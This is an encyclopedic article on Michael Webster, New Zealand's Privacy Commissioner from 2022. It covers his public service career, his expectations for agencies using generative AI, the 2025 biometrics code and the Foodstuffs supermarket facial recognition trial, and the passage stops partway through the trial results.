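# Michael Webster, New Zealand Privacy Commissioner from 2022

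## Career in the public service and appointment as Privacy Commissioner

Michael Webster is a New Zealand public servant who has been the country's Privacy Commissioner since 5 July 2022. The Commissioner heads the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the independent regulator that administers the Privacy Act 2020, New Zealand's general law on personal information. Webster came to the post from the Cabinet Office, the secretariat to the Cabinet, where he had worked for 14 years, the last eight as its head. His term has coincided with the spread of facial recognition and generative AI, and much of his public work has been explaining what the Act requires of organisations that want to use them.

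### Early posts and the Cabinet Office

Webster has a background in administration and holds a BA (Hons) and a Master of Public Management from Victoria University of Wellington. *Michael Webster*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, lists his fields as policy development, corporate strategy, planning and risk management. According to the NZ Herald, he managed corporate strategy and planning from 1999 to 2000 at the State Services Commission, which then oversaw the public service. He was manager of strategy and performance at the Department of Internal Affairs from 2000 to 2002, then City Secretary at Wellington City Council until 2008.

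That year he became Deputy Secretary of the Cabinet, responsible for constitutional matters and honours. The Cabinet Office is part of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. After serving as acting head of the office, he took the role permanently on 18 March 2014.

The job combines two offices. As Secretary of the Cabinet, Webster recorded Cabinet's decisions and ran the process by which proposals reached it. Under DPMC's published rules, the Secretary answers to the Prime Minister for recording decisions impartially, and to Cabinet as a whole for keeping its proceedings confidential. The Secretary is a public servant and must stay politically neutral. As Clerk of the Executive Council, he served a more formal body, which Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia, describes as the Governor-General's official source of advice. The Governor-General, who represents the monarch,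 meets ministers there to formalise Cabinet's decisions, for example by making regulations. The Clerk keeps the council's records, countersigns its orders and advises on constitutional questions. DPMC also makes the Clerk responsible for the royal honours system.

Webster's work on honours involved ceremony, record-keeping and discipline. The Queen made him Secretary and Registrar of the Order of New Zealand, the New Zealand Order of Merit and the Queen's Service Order, according to a notice from DPMC (2014). In 2021 he had to write to Ron Brierley, whom the NZ Herald calls a "disgraced tycoon", to tell him that the Prime Minister was considering asking the Queen to cancel his knighthood. Brierley gave it up first. Regulators also follow set procedures to notify powerful people that they may face sanctions.

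After Webster left the Cabinet Office, King Charles III made him a Commander of the Royal Victorian Order (CVO), an honour for personal service to the sovereign, in a New Year Honours list. In a statement from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner at the time, Webster said he had supported "three Governors-General and three Prime Ministers". He had served governments led by both main parties, under John Key and Bill English of National and Jacinda Ardern of Labour. His formal duties, as listed by DPMC, included administering the convention on access to the documents of a previous administration, which, like privacy law, deals with who may see information.

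The part of the job most relevant to his later work is the Cabinet Manual, the published guide to how New Zealand's central government takes decisions. It covers matters including ministers' conduct, conflicts of interest and what an outgoing government may do between an election and the swearing-in of its successor. In *IPANZ Presentation*, a talk to the Institute of Public Administration New Zealand a few weeks before a general election, Webster (2017) traced the authority of the manual, which is not a statute, to each new Cabinet's decision to adopt it.

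His office had just revised the Manual for the first time since 2008. The office asked every department and minister's office for comments and consulted other bodies, including the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, on particular chapters. It then tested the text on a group of senior officials and a group of ministers before taking it to Cabinet. The new edition warned ministers against giving the impression that one lobby group had an unfair advantage, and former ministers against using confidential information to benefit themselves or their families. It also strengthened the expectation that government would publish Cabinet papers on significant policy without waiting for a request. Much of a privacy regulator's work also involves drafting rules of conduct, consulting the people who will have to follow them and publishing the result in plain language.

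Webster closed the talk by distinguishing compliance-based ethics from integrity-based ethics, drawing on an old State Services Commission paper. The compliance-based approach sets out detailed procedures and polices errors. The integrity-based approach keeps clear rules and sanctions against illegal behaviour, but emphasises shared values and encouraging people to act well. He placed the Manual towards the integrity end, saying that "much of it is an exhortation to appropriate behaviour."

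The Manual's exhortations carried weight because Cabinet had adopted it and its readers worked for or alongside ministers. In a minute that Webster signed as Secretary, released by DPMC (2017), Cabinet agreed that ministers, their offices and people working in government must observe the guidance. A Privacy Commissioner, however, writes for every business, school and club in the country, most of which have made no such agreement.

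### The Commissioner and the Privacy Act

The Privacy Act 2020 replaced a 1993 law and took effect on 1 December 2020. It applies to organisations and people it calls "agencies", including government departments, companies, schools and churches. Exemptions include courts acting judicially and news media doing news work. Personal information means information about an identifiable person, even if it is false. Webster (2023) told a business audience in *Privacy Commissioner speech to EMA about AI* that this includes fake social media profiles and deepfake images.

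At the centre of the Act are the information privacy principles (IPPs), which follow information from the moment an agency gathers it. There were 13 when Webster took office:

- IPPs 1 to 4 deal with collection. An agency needs a lawful purpose, must need the information for that purpose, and must collect it fairly.
- IPP 5 requires the agency to keep the information secure.
- IPPs 6 and 7 let people ask for the information an agency holds about them and ask it to make corrections.
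- IPPs 8 and 9 concern accuracy and how long the agency may keep the information.
- IPPs 10 and 11 limit how the agency uses the information and whom it gives it to.
- IPP 12 covers sending information overseas, and IPP 13 covers unique identifiers, such as a customer or patient number.

Parliament has since added IPP 3A, which requires an agency to notify a person when it collects information about them from another source. According to *Explaining New Zealand Privacy Act 2020* (Rijo, 2026), this duty began in May 2026.

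The information privacy principles (IPPs) are general and leave much open to interpretation. The Office acknowledged in a November 2026 statement that lawyers often answer privacy questions with "it depends" (LiveNews.co.nz, *New guidance gives agencies’ confidence about how Privacy Act works*, 2026). The Commissioner has two main ways to make the principles more definite, guidance and codes of practice. Guidance explains how the Office reads the Act, and an agency that ignores it breaks no rule unless it also breaches the Act. Codes of practice are binding, and the Commissioner issues them after public consultation. They make the IPPs stricter or looser for a particular sector, activity or kind of information. Codes already covered health, telecommunications and credit reporting when Webster became Commissioner. People can complain about a breach of a code just as they can about a breach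 of the Act.

Handling complaints is the older and more routine part of the Office's work. The Office investigates complaints and tries to help the two sides settle, and it closed 769 complaints in the year to June 2020. The Human Rights Review Tribunal hears cases that do not settle and can order an agency to pay compensation, which the Office cannot do.

The Office is a Crown entity. The state funds it, but ministers do not direct its decisions. The Commissioner examines bills and government policies that affect personal information and comments on them publicly, unlike a Cabinet Secretary, whose service is confidential. The Commissioner must also consider interests other than privacy. As Webster reminded the business audience, the Act requires him, whenever he performs a function or exercises a power, to have regard to government and businesses being able to achieve their objectives efficiently.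 Any limit he sets on a new technology must therefore take some account of what an agency hopes to gain from it.

### The appointment in 2022

Webster's predecessor, John Edwards, was a lawyer who served as Commissioner from February 2014 to the end of 2021. *Government announces preferred candidate for Information Commissioner* (2021), the British government's notice that it wanted him to head its own data protection regulator, describes him as a specialist in information law with 20 years of legal practice.

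Recruiting Edwards's successor took longer than his notice period, and the Office prepared for the gap. Scoop's *Liz MacPherson Appointed As Deputy Privacy Commissioner To Manage Transition* carries Edwards's announcement that MacPherson would become the first Deputy Privacy Commissioner, for up to 12 months. Because the law provides for a deputy, she could perform all the Commissioner's functions while the post was vacant. MacPherson had been Government Statistician and New Zealand's first Chief Data Steward, and had worked in the Office since April 2020. She ran it for the first half of 2022.

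The Governor-General appointed Michael Lindo Charles Webster as Privacy Commissioner for five years from 5 July 2022, according to a notice dated 26 May (New Zealand Gazette, 2022). Kris Faafoi, the Labour Minister of Justice, signed the notice and announced the appointment on 8 June. Hageman (2022) reported in *Aotearoa gets a new Privacy Commissioner* that Faafoi gave as his reasons Webster's career spent on good governance, codes of conduct and behaviour, and compliance with statutes and constitutional conventions. Faafoi did not mention any experience of privacy law or technology.

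Webster's five-year term ends in early July 2027. He made a statement as Commissioner on 25 November 2026, which LiveNews.co.nz reprinted in *When it comes to privacy, New Zealand needs to lift its game* (2026). The government does not appear to have announced a second term or a successor. A second term is possible, since the government reappointed Edwards in March 2019, as GovTech Review's *NZ Privacy Commissioner reappointed to role* (2019) reported.

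On 28 July 2022, three weeks after Webster started, the Office held a public "fireside chat" with him. One participant questioned his qualifications, remarking that he had no law degree. He also had not worked directly in privacy. An IAPP columnist found him "unfazed". Webster replied that he had experts around him, both in the Office and in the wider profession, and that he meant to go out and meet them.

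The columnist also pointed to the precedent of Dame Marie Shroff, the second Privacy Commissioner, who like Webster had been Secretary of the Cabinet. She held that office from 1987 to 2003 and then spent more than a decade as Commissioner. She had also worked at the State Services Commission, as Webster had, and before that as a journalist and a teacher. Her appointment shows that governments had already thought the Cabinet Office suitable training for the post, but it is weaker evidence that a newcomer could master the Act. The columnist favoured Webster, being "thrilled" with the appointment, and the association had just booked him to speak at its November conference. Still, the columnist knew the field, thought him well informed and could see that he had worked hard to learn the subject.

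### First priorities

Webster told the July audience that he would take time to settle his priorities, but he already named several. He said privacy should matter to everyone in an agency, not only to the privacy officer, whom each agency must appoint under the Act. It should be part of ordinary business instead of a compliance task added at the end, and senior leaders should set the tone. This applied the integrity-based approach of his 2017 talk to privacy. In 2017 he had called the Cabinet Manual a taonga, a Māori word for something treasured, and in 2022 he used the same word for personal information. The Office was already working out what place te ao Māori, the Māori world view, should have in New Zealand's approach to privacy, and he wanted that work to continue.

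He also talked about a "privacy ecosystem" that included government bodies, companies, iwi (Māori tribes), advocacy groups, other regulators and Parliament. He wanted the Office to shift the balance of its resources from dealing with agencies one at a time towards "one-to-many" work, which reaches a whole class of agencies together. He added that he would use his enforcement powers where they fitted the case.

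A month later, Webster gave more detail in an interview, *Aotearoa's new Privacy Commissioner shares focus moving forward* (Hageman, 2022). He said that bodies such as the Ministry of Education and the new Health New Zealand hold huge amounts of sensitive information, and that the Office needed to stay close to them. He wanted more contact with private companies and community groups, and especially with vulnerable people, whose privacy rights might suffer disproportionately. He also said that the European Union regards New Zealand's privacy law as equivalent to its own, which brings trade benefits, and that his Office was watching developments abroad.

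The fullest list dates from 25 September 2023, in the speech to the EMA, an employers' association. Webster said there that he would count himself successful when agencies treated privacy as seriously as health and safety or good financial reporting. For the medium term he gave the Office four objectives:

- to engage and empower people and communities who are more vulnerable to serious privacy harm;
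- to work in partnership with Māori to take a te ao Māori perspective on privacy;
- to set clear expectations, so that agencies can be more certain of their responsibilities;
- to use its full range of investigation and compliance powers promptly, where necessary, to hold agencies accountable for serious privacy harm.

All four can be traced to what Webster said in his first two months. He made commitments on te ao Māori and enforcement in the July discussion, then expressed concern for vulnerable people and argued for clear guidance in the August interview. The programme therefore took shape before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and generative AI became a public issue, and he did not rebuild it afterwards.

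Webster was already talking a good deal about technology in 2022. In July he said that digital innovation would bring large benefits, but that an agency able to do something with data should always ask whether it should. He wanted to see how the big technology companies would demonstrate compliance with the Act, especially for information about children and young people, and said he would look beyond what they said to what they did. In August he talked about digitisation and online harm, and said the Office was reviewing its 2021 position paper on biometrics. Neither account records him mentioning AI.

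By the time of the EMA speech, AI was his main subject, and he applied his existing framework to it. He told the employers that the Act is technology neutral, meaning it gives people the same protection whether an agency holds their information on paper, stores it digitally or collects it with facial recognition. In that sense AI was "just another new technology", although he acknowledged that both experts and ordinary people were deeply worried about it.

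## Expectations for generative AI and other AI tools

The Privacy Act already covered AI, so Webster could respond to ChatGPT without waiting for Parliament to pass a new law. He first wrote to government agencies about generative AI, tools that produce text, images, video or code on request. As RNZ reported in *Artificial intelligence privacy warnings issued for companies, departments* (2023), he urged them not to adopt these tools without a proper assessment and signalled the need for a whole-of-government response. He then published "expectations" setting out the steps he wanted every agency in the country to take before using them.

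### From seven points to eight

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2023) released the first version on 25 May 2023, with seven points. The Office expected agencies to get approval from senior leaders, check that the tool is necessary and proportionate, and carry out a privacy impact assessment, a written check of a project's privacy risks made before it starts. It also expected them to be open with customers, prepare for questions of accuracy and access, have a person review the output, and keep personal or confidential information out of any tool whose provider might retain it.

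Three weeks later, on 15 June, Webster replaced his May expectations with a list of eight, titled *Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The new list added a separate expectation that agencies engage with Māori, whom he had previously mentioned only among the groups whose feedback an agency should seek during its assessment. He now asked agencies to talk with Māori about the effects on their communities and on their information as taonga, and recommended working out procedures together.

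In the May release, Webster told agencies to involve their senior leaders and privacy officer. In June, he instead asked for leaders to consider the risks fully and explicitly approve the tool, and left out the privacy officer. Under the June version, agencies had to tell people how, when and why they were using the tool before collecting information from them, but only if the use was likely to affect customers or clients. Webster also became more cautious about human review, writing in May that it "will mitigate" the risk of acting on inaccurate information and in June that it "can help mitigate" that risk.

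On 21 September the Office published longer guidance, *Artificial intelligence and the Information Privacy Principles*. It covers much more than generative AI, including systems that classify information, recognise speech or handwriting, or automate work people did until recently. The Office divides the life of an AI tool into stages, from gathering training data to acting on the output, and applies the IPPs at every stage. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region, 13 Oct. 2023*, Daimhin Warner, a privacy consultant who led the IAPP in New Zealand, called the guidance and the earlier expectations timely.

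The Office interprets the Act to mean that an agency collects personal information when an AI tool answers its question about someone, even if the answer is false. It also says the exception for "publicly available" information may not cover data scraped from the internet, because some of it may come from social media profiles that require a login. And an AI system may find a pattern in someone's behaviour distinctive enough to count as a unique identifier, in which case IPP 13 would apply.

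### The risks and the law behind each expectation

Developers train generative models on vast amounts of material, including personal information, and an agency that buys the finished tool may be unable to tell whether the developers collected that information fairly. Gaps in the training material also produce bias. The tools make errors of fact and logic in confident-sounding answers, so fluent wording is not evidence that an answer is correct.

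The requests and documents that users enter as prompts carry a separate risk, because the provider may keep them and train future models on them. Webster discussed this at a health technology conference in May 2025, citing a Cisco consumer survey. In *Privacy concerns rise as AI adoption grows*, McBeth (2025) reports that 84% worried that data entered into AI tools might become public, yet nearly a third of users had entered personal or confidential information.

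The rights of access and correction in IPPs 6 and 7 are the hardest to apply to AI tools. A trained model has no file on each person that an agency could open and amend, but some prompts may still extract personal information from it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner acknowledges that there may be "no practical way to access or correct it". The Office advises agencies to check before buying a tool whether they could meet people's requests to see or correct their information. It also recommends, on its AI page, that agencies in doubt not use AI tools to handle personal information.

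Webster presented the eight expectations as a single list, without separating legal duties from advice. Set against the IPPs, they divide roughly as follows.

| Expectation | Main risk | Standing in law |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership approval | Staff adopt a tool that nobody has assessed | Good practice |
| Necessity and proportionality | The agency exposes personal information for little gain | Partly law: IPP 1 requires a need for the information, but not for the tool |
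| Privacy impact assessment | Problems with training data, security or bias emerge too late | Good practice |
| Transparency | People do not know where their information goes | Largely law, under IPP 3 |
| Engagement with Māori | Bias, and misuse of information that Māori treasure | Good practice |
| Procedures for accuracy and access | Confident errors, and models that nobody can search or correct | Law in substance, under IPPs 6, 7 and 8 |
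| Human review | The agency acts on a wrong or biased output | Good practice, but often necessary to satisfy IPP 8 |
| No retention or disclosure by the tool | The provider keeps prompts and trains on them | Partly law: IPPs 5 and 10 to 12 restrict this without banning it outright |

IPP 8 requires agencies to take reasonable steps to ensure that information is accurate before they use it, and where AI makes decisions about people, the Office considers human review generally necessary. It also warns of "automation blindness", people's difficulty in noticing mistakes made by a computer they oversee. An agency therefore has to give its reviewers enough time and authority to overrule the AI.

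### A chatbot on a company website

Webster gave employers a worked case in his September 2023 speech to the EMA. A company wants a generative AI chatbot on its website to answer common questions and take details for following up enquiries. Webster offered only a list of questions to ask, but together with the expectations and the September guidance they imply a fairly complete procedure:

1. Senior managers consider the risks and approve the project. They also find out whether staff are already using AI tools without the company's knowledge.
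2. The company asks whether it needs generative AI for this. A page of common questions and an online form might do the job while collecting less information.
3. It carries out a privacy impact assessment before buying. This means reading the provider's terms, asking what data the developer trained the model on, and testing the chatbot's answers.
4. It tells visitors, before they type anything, that they are using an AI tool and what will happen to their words. If it wants to train a model on the conversations, it explains that too and considers letting people opt out.
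5. It talks with Māori who may use the service, for instance about how well an overseas model handles te reo Māori, the Māori language.
6. It works out how to find and correct what the chatbot records or generates about a customer. If the chatbot wrongly states that someone owes money, that statement is personal information.
7. A person checks the chatbot's output before the company acts on it, for example before it refuses a refund.
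8. The company chooses a provider whose contract rules out keeping the conversations or training on them.

The expectations fit this case badly at the last two steps. A chatbot replies at once, so nobody can review each answer before a customer relies on it. Webster's question about how the company will test that the model "remains reliable over time" suits the case better than his expectation of human review. The company also cannot keep personal information out of a tool whose purpose includes taking people's details, so it depends on the contract. Webster also asked whether customers could get the same information another way, since some people dislike chatbots or do not know how to use them.

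### Black boxes and fire

Webster was making a point about law when he described AI as "just another new technology". Later in the same speech, he described the technology itself as unusual, a black box that turns data into patterns. He said even the "tech titans" who paid for it were unsure what they had created or how it worked. He also warned that ChatGPT can mislead users into feeling that something understands them.

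These two views are hard to combine. Webster told the employers that privacy law relies on people who understand context and take responsibility for their actions. An agency that cannot find out how a tool reached its answer will struggle to explain that answer to the person it affects. His solution was for agencies to put in the effort at the start, when choosing the tool and deciding what information to give it.

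He oversimplified when he told the audience that a system cannot make an image of a person who is absent from its training data. Moments earlier, he had described people uploading a selfie and getting back anime or pop art portraits of themselves, which doesn't require the training data to include them. Deepfakes can work the same way, so keeping someone's photographs out of training data does not fully protect that person.

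He had also heard people compare generative AI to the discovery of fire, and asked the employers to imagine having fire but no fireplaces, fire escapes, alarms or fire engines. People live safely with fire because they have learned how it behaves and taken precautions, including what he called "sensible regulations". He said good AI likewise needs the right data, purpose and governance. The comparison arguably supports more regulation than he was asking for, since societies control fire with rules written specifically for it.

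### Māori information and AI

Māori make up nearly a fifth of New Zealand's population, and most public AI tools come from overseas. Webster told the employers that his Office had heard three concerns. Foreign systems may be biased or inaccurate when dealing with Māori. Developers may collect Māori information without building trust, and then represent taonga in ways that violate tapu (sacredness) and tikanga (custom). And organisations, including the Crown, may leave Māori out of decisions about tools that affect them.

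Webster returned to the subject in July 2026, saying that protecting privacy must go together with recognising Māori perspectives on data, culture and collective rights, according to *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data* by the Māori broadcaster Waatea News. The article paraphrases him throughout and attributes many of the more specific warnings, such as those about AI developers using Māori language and imagery without consent, to unnamed experts.

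The mention of collective rights matters because the Act protects identifiable individuals. Supporters of Māori data sovereignty hold that iwi, hapū (clans) and whānau (families) also have a lasting interest in information about them, but the IPPs give an iwi no general right to control data about its people. The law therefore mostly does not require the engagement with Māori that the Commissioner expects. The duty in section 21 to take account of cultural perspectives on privacy falls on the Commissioner.

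Webster has done more about this within his own Office. In 2025 it set up Te Ranga Tautiaki, a panel of Māori experts who advise it. However, the Office's formal goal has become slightly weaker. In 2023 Webster promised to "work in partnership with Māori" to take a te ao Māori perspective, whereas the objective in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Statement of Intent* (2026) is to "take account of" such perspectives. The document still mentions partnering with Māori elsewhere.

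### Deepfakes, smart glasses and newer tools

In February 2026 the Office joined more than 50 other regulators in signing the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*. People had used AI systems, some built into social media, to make intimate or defamatory images of others without consent. In response, the regulators asked developers and users of these systems to build in safeguards, explain what the systems can do, remove harmful content quickly on request and give children extra protection.

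Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, welcomed the international discussion but doubted that it would achieve much on its own. She told RNZ, in *AI and privacy* (2026), that real change would have to come from Parliament, and suggested a ban on "nudify" apps as an easy first step. She pointed out that the Commissioner is concerned only with how AI tools relate to the Privacy Act, and that compensation under the Act would typically make no difference to huge technology companies.

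Smart glasses look like ordinary eyewear but can record video and, with an AI app, recognise and describe what the wearer sees. In *Privacy Commissioner sets expectations about smart glasses* (2026), which the Office released on 28 August, Webster worried that wearers could easily film people covertly, and said facial recognition would increase his concern. He asked wearers to tell people when they are recording rather than rely on the glasses' warning light, and said it was good practice to get consent before filming particular people.

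Most private wearers are not legally bound to follow Webster's expectations, because the Act has an exception for information that individuals collect or use for personal or domestic purposes, such as photographs to share with family. The exception does not apply if the collection, use or sharing would be "highly offensive". That depends on how the person films, how sensitive the information is and how vulnerable the subject is. Disabling the warning light could make the filming more offensive. Webster's everyday test was whether an onlooker would probably find the recording "creepy". Other laws may apply, including the criminal law on intimate recordings.

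The exception for personal use does not cover an employer that gives staff smart glasses for work. The employer must have a lawful purpose for recording, be open about it and avoid unfair or unreasonably intrusive collection. Webster also asked people not to assume that every wearer is a creep, since the glasses can describe surroundings to someone who is blind. But he agreed that New Zealand should look again at its legal framework for such devices. This was a notable concession because he had defended technology-neutral law, although a revised exception for personal use could also be technology-neutral.

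He has said less about other recent tools. His one prominent remark on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, was about their use in cyber attacks. The Office does not appear to have issued specific guidance on AI note-taking, and professional bodies have had to apply the Act themselves. The Veterinary Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on AI Transcription and Client Privacy*, for example, reminds vets that records of their conversations with clients are personal information, which they must take reasonable steps to protect. Webster also does not appear to have spoken publicly about dangers from advanced AI beyond privacy and security, such as people losing control of it, though his 2023 comments on black boxes come closest.

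### How well the approach works

Like the Office's other guidance, the expectations are not binding, so a customer cannot bring a complaint merely because a company skipped senior approval or wrote no privacy impact assessment. They may still matter indirectly, because several IPPs require "reasonable" steps, and an agency that ignored the regulator's published advice would probably find it harder to show that its steps were reasonable.

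There is little evidence that organisations follow Webster's expectations, and what exists is discouraging. MyHR, a company that advises small and medium-sized businesses on employment, found that only 5.7% of the New Zealand businesses it tracks had an AI policy, although as many as 87% of workplaces used AI. The share with a policy was 14.3% among firms with more than 100 employees and 2.3% among those with five or fewer, according to *New Zealand firms race to adopt AI, but policies lag* (Mitchell, 2026). MyHR has a commercial interest in the problem, and a firm could meet some of Webster's expectations without a written policy. Still, it is hard to see how leaders in most of these workplaces could have considered the risks and approved the tools. By late 2026 businesses were adopting policies faster, with almost as many MyHR clients adopting their first in three months as in the first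 half of the year.

In November 2026, Webster complained that organisations often consider privacy only after they have bought the technology or collected the data, LiveNews.co.nz reported. Three and a half years earlier, he had asked for privacy to be considered first. In the Office's 2026 survey, 67% of people were concerned about government agencies or businesses using AI to make decisions about them, up from 62% in 2025.

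The Office has also let its material become outdated. In 2023 it promised to keep its expectations under review and planned to update its September guidance over time. Yet in July 2026 its expectations page still listed GPT-4 and Bard among the prominent tools, though Google had dropped the Bard name in early 2024. LiveNews.co.nz's list of guidance the Office developed in 2025/26 covers children's information, education, biometrics and indirect collection, but not general AI tools.

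The old product names in the 2023 documents do little harm, because the questions about training data, retention and accuracy still apply. A larger problem is that Webster's expectations are based on someone typing a prompt, reading the answer and then deciding what to do. An AI agent may search a company's files, send messages and change records before anyone checks, so the employer needs to know which actions require approval and how much access to give. The documents offer principles for working this out but no examples, and small firms are the least likely to manage it without help.

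Webster made his fullest case for broad principles in a December 2025 speech to privacy professionals, mainly about surveillance and facial recognition. Webster (2025) argued that no legislature can foresee every situation, and that a detailed rule may be too strict for one organisation and too lax for another. Detailed rules are also slow to change, and those written for a particular technology may not last. Principles let agencies comply in different ways as long as they can justify their choices. Developments in AI since 2023 support him to some extent, because a statute drafted around that year's chatbots would already need amending, while the IPPs applied to smart glasses at work without change. The Human Rights Commission (2026) likewise concluded that New Zealand need not start from scratch, because existing law provides strong foundations for governing AI.

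But his argument is strongest against detailed statutes, and he could issue a binding code of practice without going to Parliament, as he did for biometrics in 2025. He does not appear to have proposed one for generative AI.

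## Facial recognition and the biometrics code

By July 2025 Webster had issued a binding code on biometric processing, which is the use of software to compare or analyse people's physical or behavioural features, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Its best-known form is facial recognition, which compares a face in an image with stored faces. In October 2021, when John Edwards was Commissioner, the Office had considered the Act's principles and regulatory tools "currently sufficient" for biometric systems, according to the IAPP's *NZ privacy commissioner outlines regulation of biometrics* (2021). Before issuing the code, Webster investigated a supermarket company that was scanning the face of everyone who entered 25 of its stores.

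### From position paper to code

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Taking the measure of biometrics*, the Office wrote the 2021 paper partly in response to Māori data sovereignty advocates and to a 2020 report, funded by the Law Foundation, that argued for more regulation of facial recognition. The Office had changed its position by August 2022, a month after Webster started, when it argued in a consultation paper that there was a "strong case" for doing more. Buddle Findlay, in *Regulation of biometrics in Aotearoa New Zealand*, linked the change to news stories about organisations using biometrics, or considering it, to identify customers and detect crime.

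NZTech, which represents technology companies, replied that further regulation was not the answer and that the industry should instead have encouragement to follow best practice. Most submitters thought some further intervention would help, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Summary of public engagement* (2022) records. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometrics papers, past consultation, and history* gives the later steps:

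- In December 2022 Webster announced that he would explore a code.
- In July and August 2023 the Office tested proposals on selected organisations and experts, and received 54 submissions.
- In April 2024 it published an exposure draft, an early version for comment, which drew 250 submissions.
- In December 2024 Webster announced that he intended to issue a code and opened the formal consultation that the Act requires. It drew 146 submissions.

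Webster issued the biometrics code on 21 July 2025. Almost all the members of the public who made submissions in the last two rounds of consultation were worried about biometrics or opposed to them. Organisations could already use the technology under the general privacy principles, but some submitters thought Webster was about to legalise it. A Commissioner has no power to permit or prohibit biometrics across the board, so he could only change the conditions for using them.

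### What changed between the drafts

The table follows the main disputes through the three versions. It draws on the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Report back on consultation* (2024) and its *Summary of submissions* (2025).

| Subject | April 2024 draft | December 2024 draft | Final code | What submitters wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping faces from websites | Restricted | No specific limit | No specific limit | Broad support for the restriction in 2024; privacy-sector submitters later welcomed its removal |
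| Safeguards | Eight listed, including consent with an opt-out | Left to guidance | Left to guidance | Most organisations preferred guidance; some wanted the list in the code |
| Tracking attention or fatigue | Restricted, with a safety exception | No limit | Safety uses only | Some feared that employers would monitor staff |
| Inferring emotion | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | More opposed the limit than supported it |
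| Time for existing users | Six months | Nine months | Nine months, after a three-month delay before the code began | Users wanted at least 12 months |

Businesses also won a change to the necessity test. The December draft required them to show that no alternative could reasonably achieve their purpose. They objected that biometrics usually replace a manual or digital process, so an alternative nearly always exists. Under the final wording, an alternative rules out biometrics only if it carries less privacy risk and could reasonably achieve the purpose "as effectively". The Office called this a small clarification, but it matters to a company whose existing method works less well than biometrics would.

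Webster kept the code's limit on using biometrics to detect emotions. Businesses, industry bodies and some government agencies had wanted to analyse callers' voices, manage crowds at protests or spot problem gamblers. Some proposed allowing this if people consented, but he did not add that exception.

Tahu Kukutai, a professor at the University of Waikato, thought the code was much weaker than many Māori groups had expected. In Biometric Update's *New Zealand biometrics code faces Māori criticism over consent*, Kukutai points to pressure from industry groups such as NZTech and to the loss of two protections, the limit on web scraping and "free, prior and informed consent". The drafts partly support this account. The scraping limit was removed, leaving only the general requirement to collect information fairly. But the April 2024 draft listed consent as one of eight possible safeguards, to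 be adopted where relevant and reasonable, so it never gave people a general right to refuse. The final code was also binding, although NZTech had opposed any further regulation.

Other submitters had asked for a clause on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown, or for Māori oversight of the data. Webster adopted neither, but he kept a duty to consider cultural effects on Māori. Some submitters had objected to this duty because it singled out one group or required businesses to do this kind of assessment.

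### How the code differs from the general principles

Webster said of biometrics, "It is not just information about us, it is us," in TheLawyerMag's *Privacy commissioner issues new Biometric Processing Privacy Code*. For automated systems, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) replaces each information privacy principle with a rule of the same number, though six of the rules repeat the principle unchanged. The code covers checking that someone is who they claim to be, picking a person out by comparison with stored records, and categorising people or inferring things about them. It excludes comparisons that people make mainly by eye, and health agencies' use of health information, which has its own code.

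**Rule 1** contains the largest change. IPP 1 already requires a lawful purpose and a need. Under Rule 1, the agency must also show that the system works and that no less risky alternative would work as well. It must have reasonable safeguards, and reasonable grounds to believe that the processing is proportionate to its likely effects on people.

The agency judges proportionality by weighing the benefit against the privacy risk. A public benefit, or a clear benefit to the people whose features the system processes, need only outweigh the risk, but a private benefit to the agency must outweigh it "to a substantial degree". A shop can therefore justify a system meant to prevent assaults more easily than one meant to cut its wage bill.

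An agency that cannot yet show that its system is effective and necessary may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once by up to six more. The agency must still have safeguards and a proportionate purpose from the first day.

**Rule 3** strengthens the requirement to notify people. Before or while collecting biometric information, an agency must tell people clearly and conspicuously that it is collecting it, for what specific purpose, and whether they have an alternative. It must offer an alternative only if that is a reasonable safeguard in the circumstances. It must also summarise how long it keeps the information and explain how to complain. Some advocacy groups and government agencies wanted Webster to make organisations publish their proportionality assessments, but the Office replied that this was probably beyond his powers. An agency need only say where its assessment is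 available, or whether people can ask for it. Since 1 May 2026, rule 3A has applied similar duties to biometric information collected from someone other than the person it is about.

**Rule 10** keeps IPP 10's limits on using information for a new purpose and adds limits specific to biometrics. It bars agencies from using biometrics to infer emotion, personality, mental state or health, or to sort people by traits such as ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation. It makes exceptions for accessibility, serious threats to safety and ethically approved research. People can expressly authorise agencies to infer health information, but not emotion. The limit covers software that infers anger from a voice, but not software that detects a raised voice, because anyone could hear that. Agencies may estimate age if they meet rule 1, which matters for age checks on social media.

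Rule 10 also stops a shop with years of ordinary camera footage from running it through facial recognition without first meeting tests much like those in rule 1.

The code makes smaller changes in four other rules. Rule 2 slightly narrows the grounds for getting a person's image from someone else, and rule 6 lets people ask what type of biometric information an agency holds. Rule 12 requires comparable protection when that information goes overseas, and rule 13 applies the limits on unique identifiers to biometric templates, which are numerical versions of a face or voice.

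The code took effect on 3 November 2025 for new uses. Agencies already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. Webster or his successor must begin a review by 3 November 2028.

### The supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island is the franchisor of more than 300 stores, including the New World and PAK'nSAVE supermarkets. It tested facial recognition in 25 of them from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The company and the press usually call this seven-month test a six-month trial. Webster had recommended that the company run a trial. In April he opened an inquiry into it and said he would ask whether the technology made "a practical and statistically significant difference" to retail crime compared with less intrusive options, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island's FRT trial starts today*.

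Cameras captured the face of each person entering, and the software compared it with that store's watchlist, which held the faces of people whom staff had linked to earlier incidents. If a match scored above a threshold, the system alerted staff. Two trained employees had to check the match before anyone acted.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports that the system made 225,972,004 scans, counting repeat visits, and deleted 99.999% of the images within a minute. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the system's 1,742 alerts, leaving 534, or about 31%, unconfirmed.

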